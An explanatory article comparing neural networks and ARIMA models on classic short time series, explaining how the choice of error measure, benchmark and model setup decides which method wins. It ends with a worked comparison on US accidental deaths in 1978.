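# Neural networks versus ARIMA on classic time series: US accidental deaths, airline passengers, lynx, sunspots and the Nile

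## The two kinds of model and how a contest between them is run

A time series is an ordered list of measurements of one quantity taken at equal intervals, such as the number of airline passengers each month or sunspots each year. Forecasting a series means estimating its future values from its past ones. One of the standard tools is a family of linear models called ARIMA, which the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins made popular in the 1970s. Since the late 1980s, researchers have proposed artificial neural networks as a replacement. A neural network also computes a forecast from past values, but its response to those values can be a curve, while an ARIMA model's is a straight line.

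Researchers have compared neural networks and ARIMA models on a handful of short, famous series and published opposite answers about which forecasts better, sometimes for the same series. Part of the reason is the data, since a flexible formula can only help where the relationship between past and future values is curved. The rest comes from choices the researcher makes in setting up the comparison: which ARIMA model to use, how big to make the network, how many observations to hold back for the test, how far ahead to forecast, and how to score the errors. When the test consists of a dozen values, any one of these choices can change which model ranks first.

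Five series come up repeatedly. Adhikari and Agrawal (2013), in *An Introductory Study on Time Series Modeling and Forecasting*, ran both kinds of model on all of them except the Nile.

| Series | Span | Frequency | Number of values | Main feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US accidental deaths | 1973–1978 | Monthly | 72 | Strong yearly pattern, little trend |
| International airline passengers | 1949–1960 | Monthly | 144 | Rising trend, with seasonal swings that grow as the level grows |
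| Canadian lynx | 1821–1934 | Yearly | 114 | Cycle of about ten years with sharp peaks |
| Sunspots | 1700–1987 | Yearly | 288 | Cycle of about eleven years, uneven in height |
| Flow of the Nile at Aswan | 1871–1970 | Yearly | 100 | Mostly noise, with a drop in level around 1898 |

These are tiny datasets by the standards of machine learning, and most of the trouble described below follows from that.

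### The linear side

The simplest member of the ARIMA family is the autoregression, or AR(p), which forecasts the next value as a weighted sum of the last p values plus a constant:

yₜ = c + φ₁yₜ₋₁ + φ₂yₜ₋₂ + … + φₚyₜ₋ₚ + εₜ

In this equation, yₜ is the value at time t, c is a constant, the φs are the weights, and εₜ is an error that nobody can predict from the past. Statisticians call a series of such errors white noise. An earlier value used as an input is called a lag, so in monthly data lag 12 is the value from the same month a year earlier.

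With one lag and a weight between −1 and 1, the forecasts drift back towards the average. Two lags can produce cycles if their weights, φ₁ and φ₂, make φ₁² + 4φ₂ negative. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of the online textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, gives the example yₜ = 8 + 1.3yₜ₋₁ − 0.7yₜ₋₂ + εₜ, whose cycles average between nine and ten steps by the chapter's formula. So the cycles in the lynx and sunspot series do not by themselves require a nonlinear model. Udny Yule devised the autoregression in 1927 to model the sunspots. *Autoregressive Models*, a university course text, refits Yule's model and compares it with a regular wave plus noise. Yule's model leaves errors much closer to white noise, though they still contain some outliers and some periodic behaviour.

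An autoregression normally assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that its average, its spread and so on do not depend on when you look. Trends and seasons break that assumption. The usual remedy is differencing: replace each value by its change from the value before, yₜ − yₜ₋₁, or from the same month last year, yₜ − yₜ₋₁₂. If the analyst does both to monthly data, the result is

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₁₂ + yₜ₋₁₃

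which is why lag 13, an odd-looking choice, keeps appearing in models of monthly series. Where the seasonal swings grow with the level, as in the airline data, the analyst usually takes logarithms first, so that a 20 per cent swing has the same size in any year.

The remaining component is the moving-average term, which puts a weight on a past forecast error instead of a past value. With a single such term the model is yₜ = c + εₜ + θεₜ₋₁. As long as θ lies between −1 and 1, this is equivalent to an autoregression on all past values, in which the single parameter θ determines every weight and the weights shrink in size by the factor |θ| at each step back.

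ARIMA(p,d,q) puts the pieces together: p past values and q past errors, after differencing the series d times. Seasonal ARIMA adds the same kinds of term at the seasonal lag, in a second bracket. The famous case is (0,1,1)(0,1,1) with period 12, the standard model for the logarithms of the airline data. Multiplied out, it reads

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + yₜ₋₁₂ − yₜ₋₁₃ + εₜ + θεₜ₋₁ + Θεₜ₋₁₂ + θΘεₜ₋₁₃

To forecast a month, the model takes the previous month's value, adds the change between the same two months a year earlier, and corrects for the errors made in the previous month and around the same time a year earlier. It has only two parameters to estimate, θ and Θ.

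Box and Jenkins also supplied a routine for choosing among these models, which Adhikari and Agrawal describe as a loop of three steps. The analyst first identifies a candidate by plotting the series, taking logarithms or differences if needed, and looking at the correlation between values one step apart, two steps apart and so on. Partial autocorrelations, which remove the influence of the lags in between, are particularly useful. If they are sizeable up to lag p and negligible beyond it, AR(p) is a natural guess. Software then estimates the weights that make the observed data most probable, which for these models is close to minimising the squared errors. Finally, the analyst checks the leftover errors. If they still show a pattern, the model has missed something predictable, and the analyst repeats the loop. Throughout, the analyst follows the rule of parsimony, which is to prefer the smallest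 model that describes the data adequately.

Software can now do much of this automatically, but some choices still require judgement. According to OTexts, deciding how to difference a series involves "a degree of subjectivity", and too much differencing creates patterns that were never in the data. Different analysts can therefore produce different ARIMA forecasts of the lynx series, and a network's win over an ARIMA model is weak evidence for the network if the ARIMA model was built carelessly.

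### The network side

Nearly all the contests on these series use one design, the feed-forward network with a single hidden layer. Faraway and Chatfield (1998), in *Time series forecasting with neural networks*, write it as NN(lags; h), with the listed lags as inputs and h units in the hidden layer. Its forecast is

ŷₜ = a₀ + Σⱼ aⱼ g(bⱼ + Σₖ wⱼₖ yₜ₋ₖ)

where k runs over the chosen lags and j over the hidden units. Working from the inside out: each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the lagged values and adds a constant, exactly as an autoregression does. It then passes the result through an S-shaped curve, typically the logistic function g(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The forecast is a weighted sum of what comes out, plus one more constant.

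The smallest network that makes sense for monthly data is perhaps NN(1, 12; 2), with last month and the same month last year as inputs and two hidden units. Written in full, with u for the weights on lag 1 and v for those on lag 12, it is

ŷₜ = a₀ + a₁g(b₁ + u₁yₜ₋₁ + v₁yₜ₋₁₂) + a₂g(b₂ + u₂yₜ₋₁ + v₂yₜ₋₁₂)

The equation has nine weights to estimate. In general, each hidden unit needs one weight per input, a constant and an output weight, and the output needs its own constant, so the total is (inputs + 2) × hidden units + 1. A network with lags 1 to 13 as inputs and four hidden units has 61 weights. The accidental deaths series has 72 values, and the first 13 can only serve as inputs, which leaves 59 to fit. That network would have more weights than data points to fit, even with no months held back for testing.

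Now suppose that the S-shaped curve is a straight line, g(z) = z. The brackets open up and the formula becomes

ŷₜ = (a₀ + Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ) + Σₖ (Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ) yₜ₋ₖ

which is a constant plus a weighted sum of past values: an autoregression. The nine weights of NN(1, 12; 2) collapse into three numbers that matter. Software for these networks makes the same link. *Neural network models*, an earlier version of a section of the Hyndman and Athanasopoulos textbook, equates a network that has p lags and no hidden units with ARIMA(p,0,0), except that nothing forces the network's weights to keep the series stationary. Hyndman and Caceres, in *nnetar*, the manual page for a widely used network function in the statistical language R, likewise describe the fitted model as analogous to AR(p) "but with nonlinear functions".

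The logistic curve is also nearly straight in its middle stretch, so an ordinary network with suitable weights can approximate an autoregression as closely as anyone likes. With enough hidden units, it can also approximate any other continuous function of the same lags. The best argument for networks in this debate is that, given this flexibility, they should never lose to an autoregression.

ARIMA models can include moving-average terms, for which a feed-forward network has no simple substitute because it receives only the lags on its input list. The logistic curve is also bounded, so once training ends, every forecast from the formula above lies between a₀ plus the sum of the negative aⱼ and a₀ plus the sum of the positive ones. A series that keeps climbing will eventually leave that range. *Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (Thielbar and Dickey, 2011) cites simulations by Zhang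 and Qi in which networks did much better once the trend and the seasonal pattern were removed, although early enthusiasts had held that networks could absorb both without help.

The biggest difficulty, though, is that good weights can exist without anyone being able to find them. Thielbar and Dickey tested this on about the simplest network possible, with one lag, one hidden unit and a direct linear link from input to output. They generated ten series of 1,000 values from each of 9,600 combinations of settings, so they knew the true weights. Even when they started the fitting routine at those weights, it often failed to converge, and when it did converge, some of the estimates were absurd. They also fitted a plain AR(1) to every series. Wherever the hidden unit's curve sloped the same way as the direct link, the AR(1) fitted almost as well as the exact formula that had produced the data.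 The nonlinearity in those cases was real but practically invisible, even though the series were several times longer than any of the five classics.

### Fitting and choosing the weights

Training a network means searching for the weights that minimise the sum of squared one-step errors on the data set aside for fitting. The search starts from random weights and adjusts them until the error stops falling. It often stops at a local minimum, where the error is lower than for nearby weights but not the lowest possible, so a different random start can produce different weights and forecasts. Faraway and Chatfield found several such minima for a single nine-weight network, and from then on they refitted every model at least 50 times and kept the best result. The R function instead trains several networks from different random starts and averages their forecasts, according to RDocumentation. Neither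 method guarantees the true minimum. If a paper reports one network from one start, its results depend partly on luck. ARIMA estimates also vary between packages, which use different algorithms, but OTexts describes the differences as slight.

Even the weights that give the lowest sum of squares on the training data may forecast poorly. A formula with enough weights can overfit, which means it follows random noise in the training data as well as the pattern. Because that noise will not recur, the error is small on the past and larger on the future. The sum of squares on the training data can't reveal overfitting, because the lowest achievable sum can only fall as the model gets bigger.

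Two formulas try to correct for this by adding a penalty for size. In the form that Faraway and Chatfield use, Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are

AIC = n ln(S/n) + 2p

BIC = n ln(S/n) + p + p ln n

where S is the sum of squared errors on the training data, n is the number of values fitted, and p is now the number of parameters. The analyst picks the model with the lowest score. With 120 values each extra parameter adds 2 to the AIC and about 5.8 to the BIC. Consider adding a third hidden unit to NN(1, 12; 2), which costs four weights. The squared error has to fall by more than 6 per cent for the AIC to improve, and by more than 17 per cent for the BIC. The choice of criterion can therefore decide how big a network enters the contest. Faraway and Chatfield came to prefer the BIC for networks, having found the AIC too lenient. OTexts prefers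 a corrected version of the AIC, called AICc, whose penalty rises steeply when the parameters are many and the data few.

Differencing changes the data that a model is fitted to, so OTexts warns against using these scores to compare models with different orders of differencing. This makes them poorly suited to comparing a seasonal ARIMA model fitted to differenced logarithms with a network fitted to raw values. Comparing forecasts of data not used to build either model avoids this problem.

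### Splitting the data and forecasting ahead

Researchers usually split the series, in time order, into up to three parts. The training set is for fitting the weights, the validation set for choosing between fitted models, and the test set for judging the chosen model. *Time series forecasting with machine learning in R*, a teaching text, sets out this sequence and rules out shuffling the dates. The names vary, and Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* uses "validation" for what most people would call the test. A more serious problem is trying many networks and reporting the one that did best on the test set. The test set has then been used as a validation set, and, as Faraway and Chatfield point out, a fair measure of accuracy requires further data.

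Splitting a short series leaves little data for training. The accidental deaths series has 72 months, so holding back 12 for the test and 12 for validation leaves 48. If the model uses lag 13, those 48 months yield 35 examples for estimating perhaps 11 weights, the number in NN(1, 12, 13; 2). One practical advantage of choosing a model by AIC or BIC is that the analyst can skip the validation set and keep those 12 months for training.

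Papers also differ in what they ask of the models on the test set. A one-step forecast looks one period ahead with all earlier data known, so an error in March does no direct harm in April, when the true March figure is available. Multi-step forecasts all start from one fixed date. For an ARIMA model the recipe is to put forecasts in place of the future values that the formula calls for, and zero in place of future errors. For a network it is much the same. NN(1, 12; 2) forecasts January from real data, then takes its own January forecast as lag 1 for February, and so on. Lag 12 remains a real observation for the first year, and after that the network is running entirely on its own output. (The alternative is a network with several outputs, one per month ahead, which needs many more weights.)

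Feeding a network's forecasts back in as inputs can make later forecasts very inaccurate. Thielbar and Dickey describe a 2005 comparison by Teräsvirta in which networks fitted without constraints tended to produce explosive forecasts, the worst of which disappeared only after hand-tuning or filtering. A network can thus forecast well one step ahead and very badly twelve steps ahead. Two papers on the same series may disagree simply because they use different horizons, or because one averages squared errors and the other averages percentage errors.

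Both models ought to beat a forecast that requires no modelling, at any horizon. The naive forecast assumes that the next value will equal the last one. The seasonal naive forecast, a better benchmark for monthly data, assumes that each month will repeat the same month of the previous year. *Some simple forecasting methods*, also from an earlier version of the Hyndman and Athanasopoulos textbook, treats such rules mainly as benchmarks but says that one of them will sometimes be the best method available. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter on simple forecasts for business, cites a finding by Morlidge that half of the forecasts across several businesses did no better than assuming no change. If a paper reports that a network beat an ARIMA model but leaves out the naive forecast, the reader can't tell whether the network's forecasts were any good.

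### How the dispute began

Box and Jenkins published *Time series analysis: Forecasting and control* in 1970, and OTexts' *Further reading* still recommends the 2015 edition for anything to do with ARIMA. The challenge from neural networks came from outside statistics. In 1987 Alan Lapedes and Robert Farber of Los Alamos reported, in *Nonlinear signal processing using neural networks*, that a network could predict a chaotic series with "orders of magnitude" more accuracy than conventional methods, including a linear one. A chaotic series looks erratic but follows an exact nonlinear rule, so the test strongly favoured the network. Passenger counts and deaths have no known rule of this kind. By 1991 Tang, de Almeida and Fishwick had compared networks with the Box-Jenkins method on series that included the airline data, and reported promising results. Sharda and Patil followed in 1992. In 1993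 Hoptroff suggested that networks would let "people with little knowledge of either forecasting or neural nets" produce reasonable forecasts quickly.

Statisticians were unconvinced. Chatfield, in *Neural networks* (1993), an editorial in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, asked in the subtitle whether the method was a "forecasting breakthrough or passing fad". The review *Artificial neural network models for forecasting and decision making* (1994) found some authors who wanted networks to replace statistical models and others who feared that they were "oversold". By 1998 researchers were also studying the quality of the evidence. Adya and Collopy, in *How effective are neural networks at forecasting and prediction?* (1998), drew up eleven guidelines for deciding which published studies to take seriously.

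In the same year, Faraway and Chatfield complained that many papers by computer scientists never compared the network with a statistical method, made the comparison badly, scored forecasts of data that the model had already used, or gave too little detail for anyone to check. They added that researchers are more likely to publish a result that favours a new method than one that goes against it. If so, a count of published wins would favour networks even if the two methods were equally good.

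## What MSE, MAE and MAPE each reward

Forecasting a test set of n periods produces n errors, eₜ = yₜ − ŷₜ, and a researcher has to reduce them to one number before naming a winner. The usual choices are

MSE = (1/n) Σ eₜ²

RMSE = √MSE

MAE = (1/n) Σ |eₜ|

MAPE = (100/n) Σ |eₜ / yₜ|

The mean squared error (MSE) gives large misses heavy weight. If a 12-month test has eleven errors of 10 and one of 30, the error of 30 contributes 45 per cent of the MSE but only 21 per cent of the mean absolute error (MAE), which Adhikari and Agrawal also call MAD. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is in the same units as the data and ranks models in the same order as the MSE on any one test set. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the actual value, so a miss of 10 counts as 10 per cent when the actual value is 100 and as 100 per cent when it is 10.

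On the same test, one forecaster can have the lowest MSE, another the lowest MAE and a third the lowest MAPE. Suppose the actual values are 100, 100, 100 and 10, and three forecasters make the following errors.

| Forecaster | Absolute errors | MSE | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 8, 8, 8, 8 | **64** | **8.0** | 8 | 26% |
| Y | 0, 0, 20, 8 | 116 | 10.8 | **7** | 25% |
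| Z | 12, 12, 12, 0 | 108 | 10.4 | 9 | **9%** |

X has the lowest MSE because it has no large errors. Y has the smallest total error, but nearly all of its MSE comes from the single miss of 20. Z has the highest MAE but by far the lowest MAPE, purely because of the last period, where X and Y each miss by 8, which is 80 per cent of the actual value. If the last actual value had been 100 and the errors the same, the MAPEs of X, Y and Z would have been 8, 7 and 9 per cent.

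### The best forecast under each measure

More data would not necessarily end the disagreement, because each measure has a different ideal forecast. Suppose a forecaster knows that next month's value will be 50, 100 or 180, with equal probability, and that nothing more can be known in advance. The best single number for her to give still depends on the measure.

The mean, 110, is the forecast that minimizes expected squared error. The expected squared error of a forecast x is the variance of the outcome plus (x − mean)², and only the second term depends on x.

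The median, 100, minimizes the expected absolute error. Raising a forecast by one unit adds one to the error for every outcome below it and subtracts one for every outcome above it, so raising the forecast reduces the expected error until half of the probability lies on each side.

Minimizing percentage error requires the same balance, except that each outcome y has a weight of 1/y. The weights are 1/50, 1/100 and 1/180, and the first is bigger than the other two together. So the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is 50, the smallest possible outcome.

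Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, gives the general rule for minimizing expected MAPE. The best forecast is what Gneiting calls the (−1)-median, which is the median of the distribution obtained by multiplying the probability density of the outcome y by 1/y and rescaling it to add up to one. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018), which deals with infectious diseases, calls this median "rather exotic", although influenza forecasters commonly use MAPE.

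A more realistic case is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome follows a bell curve. If the median is 1 and the logarithm has a standard deviation σ of 0.5, the outcome falls between 0.61 and 1.65 about two-thirds of the time. The mean is exp(σ²/2), or 1.13. Weighting by 1/y moves the bell curve down by σ², so the best forecast for MAPE is exp(−σ²), or 0.78. The expected scores are as follows.

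| Forecast | MSE | MAE | MAPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.13 (mean) | **0.365** | 0.447 | 50.5% |
| 1.00 (median) | 0.382 | **0.434** | 43.4% |
| 0.78 ((−1)-median) | 0.490 | 0.475 | **38.3%** |

All three rows assume the same perfect knowledge of the distribution. Forecasting the median instead of the mean raises the MSE, and doing the reverse raises the MAE, by only 3 to 5 per cent, but forecasting the mean adds twelve percentage points to the MAPE.

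This matters more when the series is more uncertain. The mean is exp(1.5σ²) times the best MAPE forecast, which makes it 45 per cent higher when σ is 0.5 but only 1.5 per cent higher when σ is 0.1. If both models can forecast a series to within a few per cent, the difference is negligible.

The best forecast also depends on skewness. If the distribution is symmetric, the mean and median coincide, so MSE and MAE have the same best forecast, but the best forecast for MAPE is still lower. Kolassa (2020), in *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, put this argument to the organisers and users of a large forecasting competition. A later commentary, *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), works through a more skewed example, a gamma distribution with a mean of 2. The best forecasts are 2 for MSE, 1.68 for MAE and 0.69 for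 MAPE, which is about a third of the mean.

Gneiting's own, more extreme demonstration uses a simulated asset whose value swings wildly around a long-run average of 1. A "statistician" knows the process and forecasts the true mean each day, an "optimist" always forecasts 5, and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the statistician has a lower squared error than the pessimist (5.07 to 7.61). But the pessimist, who knows nothing about the process, has a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 to 0.97) and about one-eighteenth of the statistician's percentage error. If the statistician forecasts the median instead of the mean, her absolute error falls to 0.86, below the pessimist's. To minimise her percentage error, she has to forecast practically zero every day, which gives a MAPE of 100 per cent. A forecast of zero always misses by exactly 100 per cent and a positive forecast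 that is too low misses by less, but there is no limit to the percentage error of a forecast that is too high.

Something similar happens with real data. In *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, a naive method beat the means of a statistical model on both absolute and percentage error, and the researchers said the result surprised them.

### The disadvantage of least squares

The ARIMA models and networks described in the previous section are fitted by minimising squared error, or something close to it, so their forecasts estimate the mean. A researcher who scores them by MAPE is judging them on a measure they were not fitted to minimise.

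This handicap often affects the two models unequally, because one forecasts lower than the other and MAPE rewards low forecasts. In the lognormal case, a model that always forecasts 20 per cent below the true mean has an expected MAPE of about 40 per cent, against 50 per cent for a model that gets the mean exactly right. So if a network beats an ARIMA model on MAPE alone, it may just be forecasting too low. The average of the signed errors, which Adhikari and Agrawal call the mean forecast error, would help to show this.

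Logarithms complicate matters further. If an analyst fits an ARIMA model to logged data and takes the exponential of its forecast, the result is roughly the median of the original quantity. This gives the ARIMA model a small head start on MAE and MAPE over a network trained on raw values. (Some papers compute the percentage errors on the logarithms themselves, which makes them look much smaller.)

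In Adhikari and Agrawal's sunspot results, the better model depends on the error measure. They compared an AR(9) with a support vector machine, another kind of flexible nonlinear model, on 67 test years. The AR(9) had a lower MSE (484 against 793) and a slightly lower MAE (17.6 against 18.3), but a higher MAPE (60 per cent against 40 per cent). The sunspot number is close to zero in quiet years, so those few years can dominate MAPE.

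*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) found a reversal with a much more powerful network. It compared TimesFM-3, a Google network trained in advance on many series, with automatically chosen ARIMA models. One simulation imitates demand for a slow-selling product. Each period has a 30 per cent chance of an order, and the average order size is 5, so mean demand is 1.5 and median demand is zero. With histories of 200 periods, the network had a lower scaled MAE than ARIMA (0.694 against 0.939) but a higher scaled RMSE (0.797 against 0.706).

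The network's output includes nine points of a probability distribution, and its standard forecast is the median. When Ebrahim and colleagues used the average of the nine points instead, the network's score on the RMSE-type measure improved to 0.705, level with ARIMA, but its advantage on the MAE-type measure disappeared. A forecast of zero in every period did better on the MAE-type measure than any of the models, even though a shop that used it to order stock would have nothing to sell.

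The mismatch is easy enough to avoid. A network can minimise absolute errors in training if its forecasts will be judged by MAE. An ARIMA model gives an estimated distribution for each future value, from which the analyst can take the mean, the median or the (−1)-median as required. Gneiting advises telling forecasters the measure in advance or asking them for a specific quantity, such as the mean.

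### Averaging over several series

MSE and MAE depend on the units of the data, which matters only when errors are compared or averaged across series. If a model misses monthly deaths by 300 when the true figure is 9,000, and airline passengers by 15 thousand when the true figure is 450 thousand, both errors are about 3 per cent. With passengers measured in thousands, the squared errors are 90,000 and 225, so the deaths error almost entirely determines their average. Counting passengers singly would multiply their squared error by a million, and the passenger error would then dominate the average.

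MAPE was the traditional way round this. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed a different one, the mean absolute scaled error or MASE. It divides the MAE on the test set by the average error that a naive forecast makes on the training set:

MASE = MAE / [ (1/(T − m)) Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| ]

Here T is the number of training values, the sum runs from t = m + 1 to T, and m is 12 for monthly seasonal data and 1 for non-seasonal data. If the seasonal naive forecast missed deaths by 400 and passengers by 30 on average during the training years, the errors above become 0.75 and 0.5. These numbers have no units, so it makes sense to average them.

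Hyndman and Koehler's main argument for MASE was that it can be calculated when other measures can't. They used three ordinary series: one from a forecasting competition, monthly returns on Disney shares, and sales of a lubricant. The Disney and lubricant data contain exact zeros, which make MAPE infinite or undefined. Of the measures they tried, only MASE worked on all three series. It fails only if the training data never change from one period (or season) to the next, which makes the denominator zero. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, adds that MASE suits the standard test of whether two models differ by more than chance.

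MASE divides a forecast's MAE by the naive forecast's one-step error in the training period, so a value below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the forecast beat the naive one over the test period. Forecasting twelve steps ahead is usually harder than forecasting one. On short simulated series that follow an S-shaped growth curve, Ebrahim and colleagues found that the naive forecast itself had a MASE of 5.4. Because MASE is a rescaled MAE, its ideal forecast is still the median. On a single series the denominator is the same for every model, so MASE ranks models exactly as MAE does and can't help choose between models that MAE and MSE rank differently on the airline data.

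### The case for MAPE

Managers can understand a MAPE of 5 per cent without having seen the series, while a MASE of 0.75 needs a paragraph of explanation and an MSE of 334 means nothing to almost anyone. In surveys that Gneiting collected, the share of business respondents who used percentage errors was 9 per cent in 1982, 52 per cent in 1995 and 44 per cent in 2007. Only 9 per cent used squared errors in the 2007 survey. Percentages can also reflect how much harm an error does, since being 100 units short is much worse for a shop that sells 200 a month than for one that sells 10,000.

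These are good reasons for a business whose sales never come near zero, but weaker ones for a researcher who wants to know which model is better, because MAPE rewards low forecasts. The best forecasts under MAPE also do not add up. In the gamma example, two independent products each have a best forecast of 0.69, which makes 1.39 together, but the best forecast of their total is 2.67. MAPE is also commonly misused. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) criticises papers at leading machine-learning conferences for treating it as a general-purpose measure for time series and using it on data for which it is clearly unsuitable.

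Some forecasters have tried to repair MAPE by dividing each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, preferred this "symmetric" MAPE, along with MSE, for reporting the results of a single method. Despite its name, the measure penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 50 scores 67 per cent and a forecast of 150 scores 40 per cent. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026), a study of almost 48,000 monthly series, rejected the symmetric version partly for this reason and based its main results on MASE alone.

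A better compromise is to divide the MAE by the average actual value. The result is still a percentage, but a single tiny value can no longer dominate it. For X, Y and Z it gives 10.3, 9.0 and 11.6 per cent, which ranks them in the same order as MAE.

### How often the choice matters

Some evidence suggests that the choice of measure matters less in practice than in theory. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large empirical study in which different measures ranked forecasting methods in nearly the same order. Cerqueira et al. (2025), in *ModelRadar*, likewise write that although researchers have not agreed on the best measure, most measures give the same best model once the sample is large enough.

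But tests on the classic series are short (Adhikari and Agrawal used 12 months of airline data and 14 years of lynx data), so one unusual period can reverse a ranking, as it did for Z. A large sample doesn't help either when two models estimate different quantities, as the slow-selling product shows. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) recommends choosing the measure according to the type of forecast and the task it serves. The researcher should make that choice before seeing the results, since otherwise a paper could report any of X, Y and Z as the winner.

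## US accidental deaths: one series, two opposite verdicts

Adhikari and Agrawal (2013) found that a seasonal ARIMA model forecast monthly accidental deaths in the United States far better than a neural network did. In *Otimização de pesos e funções de ativação de redes neurais*, Gomes and Ludermir (2021) tried nine networks on the same series and found that all of them forecast it far better than an ARIMA model. Both studies trained their models on data from 1973 to 1977 and tested them on the twelve months of 1978, so the data can't explain the disagreement. Most of it comes from the ARIMA model in the second study, which could not use the count from the same month a year earlier.

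### The series and its seasonal model

R Documentation's *Accidental Deaths in the US 1973–1978* lists a 1991 textbook by Peter Brockwell and Richard Davis as the source of the series. The 72 monthly counts average 8,789 and range from 6,892 (February 1978) to 11,317 (July 1973). The seasonal pattern is strong and steady, with February the lowest month and July the highest in all six years. The level drifts, with the yearly total falling from 115,821 in 1973 to 104,622 in 1974 and a low of 100,741 in 1976, then rising to 105,624 by 1978.

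Brockwell and Davis fit the (0,1,1)(0,1,1) model with period 12 in *Nonstationary and Seasonal Time Series Models* (2016), a chapter of a later textbook. They first take differences at lag 12 and lag 1, which leaves 59 values. In the differenced data, the correlation between values twelve months apart is −0.33, and at 24 and 36 months it is close to zero. That suggests one seasonal error term. Among the shorter lags only lag 1 stands out, which suggests one ordinary error term. With their estimates filled in, the model is

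yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + yₜ₋₁₂ − yₜ₋₁₃ + 28.8 + εₜ − 0.478εₜ₋₁ − 0.591εₜ₋₁₂ + 0.282εₜ₋₁₃

For January 1978 the first three terms give 8,796 + 7,792 − 8,647 = 7,941, and the actual count was 7,836.

The terms in ε reduce the effect of a forecast error on later forecasts. If a month had 100 more deaths than forecast, the next forecast would rise by the full 100 without the term −0.478εₜ₋₁. With it, the next forecast and all later ones rise by 52. The term −0.591εₜ₋₁₂ similarly limits the change in the seasonal pattern, so the forecast for the same month a year later rises by a further 41. The last coefficient is the product of the other two. The current error, εₜ, has a standard deviation of about 307 deaths, or 3.5 per cent of the monthly average.

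The constant, 28.8, is more questionable. In a model with both kinds of differencing, it makes the year-on-year change grow by 28.8 deaths every month. It is the average monthly rise in that change over 59 months, from −1,257 (January 1974 compared with January 1973) to +444 (December 1978 compared with December 1977). It comes mainly from the sharp fall in deaths in 1974, and there is no reason to expect the rise to continue.

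### Two studies of six series each

Adhikari and Agrawal compared ARIMA models, neural networks and support vector machines on the lynx, sunspot, airline and accidental deaths series, a French firm's quarterly sales, and quarterly US beer production. The best ARIMA model had a lower MSE than the best network on four of the six series, and a higher one on sunspots and beer. The beer result is fragile because, of the networks with one to four hidden units, only the largest had a lower MSE than the seasonal ARIMA model on the eight test quarters.

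Adhikari and Agrawal fitted the (0,1,1)(0,1,1) seasonal ARIMA model to the logarithms of the deaths, although the seasonal swings in this series don't grow with its level. They compared it with a seasonal network that Coşkun Hamzaçebi proposed in 2008, which takes the twelve monthly values of one year as inputs and forecasts all twelve months of the next. With the four hidden units they chose, the network has 112 weights and constants to estimate from five years of data, while the ARIMA model has two parameters, or three with a constant.

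Gomes and Ludermir were mainly interested in improving networks. Their six series were the airline, deaths, lynx and Nile data, a count of internet users over 100 minutes, and British oil prices. They replaced the usual logistic curve in the hidden units with

f(z) = 1 − (1 + λeᶻ)^(−1/λ)

which is the logistic function when λ is 1. For larger λ the curve approaches its upper limit more slowly, so it is no longer symmetric. The training procedure chooses λ along with the weights, and on the deaths series the average choice was 1.97.

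Gomes and Ludermir's search for the weights combines two methods for escaping local minima. At each step the program generates several random variations on the current weights and picks the best of them, an idea from tabu search. It adopts this candidate if it is better than the current weights. It may also adopt a worse one, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on, as in simulated annealing. Ordinary training then starts from the weights this search produces. They ran the whole procedure from 100 random starts and reported averages.

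They tried three versions of the curve (free λ, logistic, and the limit as λ approaches zero) with three training routines each, which makes nine networks per series. They concluded that one of them, with free λ and a routine called Levenberg–Marquardt, beat all other models on all six series. Against ARIMA alone, their test results mostly agree, but on oil prices the ARIMA model has the lower MAPE, 0.65 per cent to 0.69. (The absolute errors for oil appear to be on different scales for the two models, so MAPE is the safer comparison.)

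### A forecast that needs no model

Neither study included the seasonal naive forecast, which is easy to work out for 1978.

| Month | 1977 count, used as the forecast | 1978 count | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 7,792 | 7,836 | 44 |
| February | 6,957 | 6,892 | −65 |
| March | 7,726 | 7,791 | 65 |
| April | 8,106 | 8,192 | 86 |
| May | 8,890 | 9,115 | 225 |
| June | 9,299 | 9,434 | 135 |
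| July | 10,625 | 10,484 | −141 |
| August | 9,302 | 9,827 | 525 |
| September | 8,314 | 9,110 | 796 |
| October | 8,850 | 9,070 | 220 |
| November | 8,265 | 8,633 | 368 |
| December | 8,796 | 9,240 | 444 |

The squared errors add up to 1,396,714, so the MSE is 116,393. The MAE is 259.5 and the MAPE is 2.85 per cent. The forecast is good until July and then consistently too low, because deaths rose in the second half of 1978.

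Both studies use the same test months, so their results can go into one table. Adhikari and Agrawal calculated their errors on counts divided by 100, so their MSEs of 3.98 and 13.99 need multiplying by 10,000.

| Forecast for 1978 | Study | MSE | MAE | MAPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seasonal ARIMA (0,1,1)(0,1,1) | Adhikari and Agrawal | 39,811 | 150 | 1.69% |
| Same month of 1977 | neither | 116,393 | 260 | 2.85% |
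| Seasonal network, 4 hidden units | Adhikari and Agrawal | 139,944 | 299 | 3.34% |
| Support vector machine | Adhikari and Agrawal | 162,034 | 333 | 3.71% |
| Best of nine networks, average of 100 starts | Gomes and Ludermir | 251,394 | 386 | 4.55% |
| Worst of nine networks, average of 100 starts | Gomes and Ludermir | 377,373 | 483 | 5.75% |
| 1973–1977 average in every month | neither | 895,227 | 780 | 9.19% |
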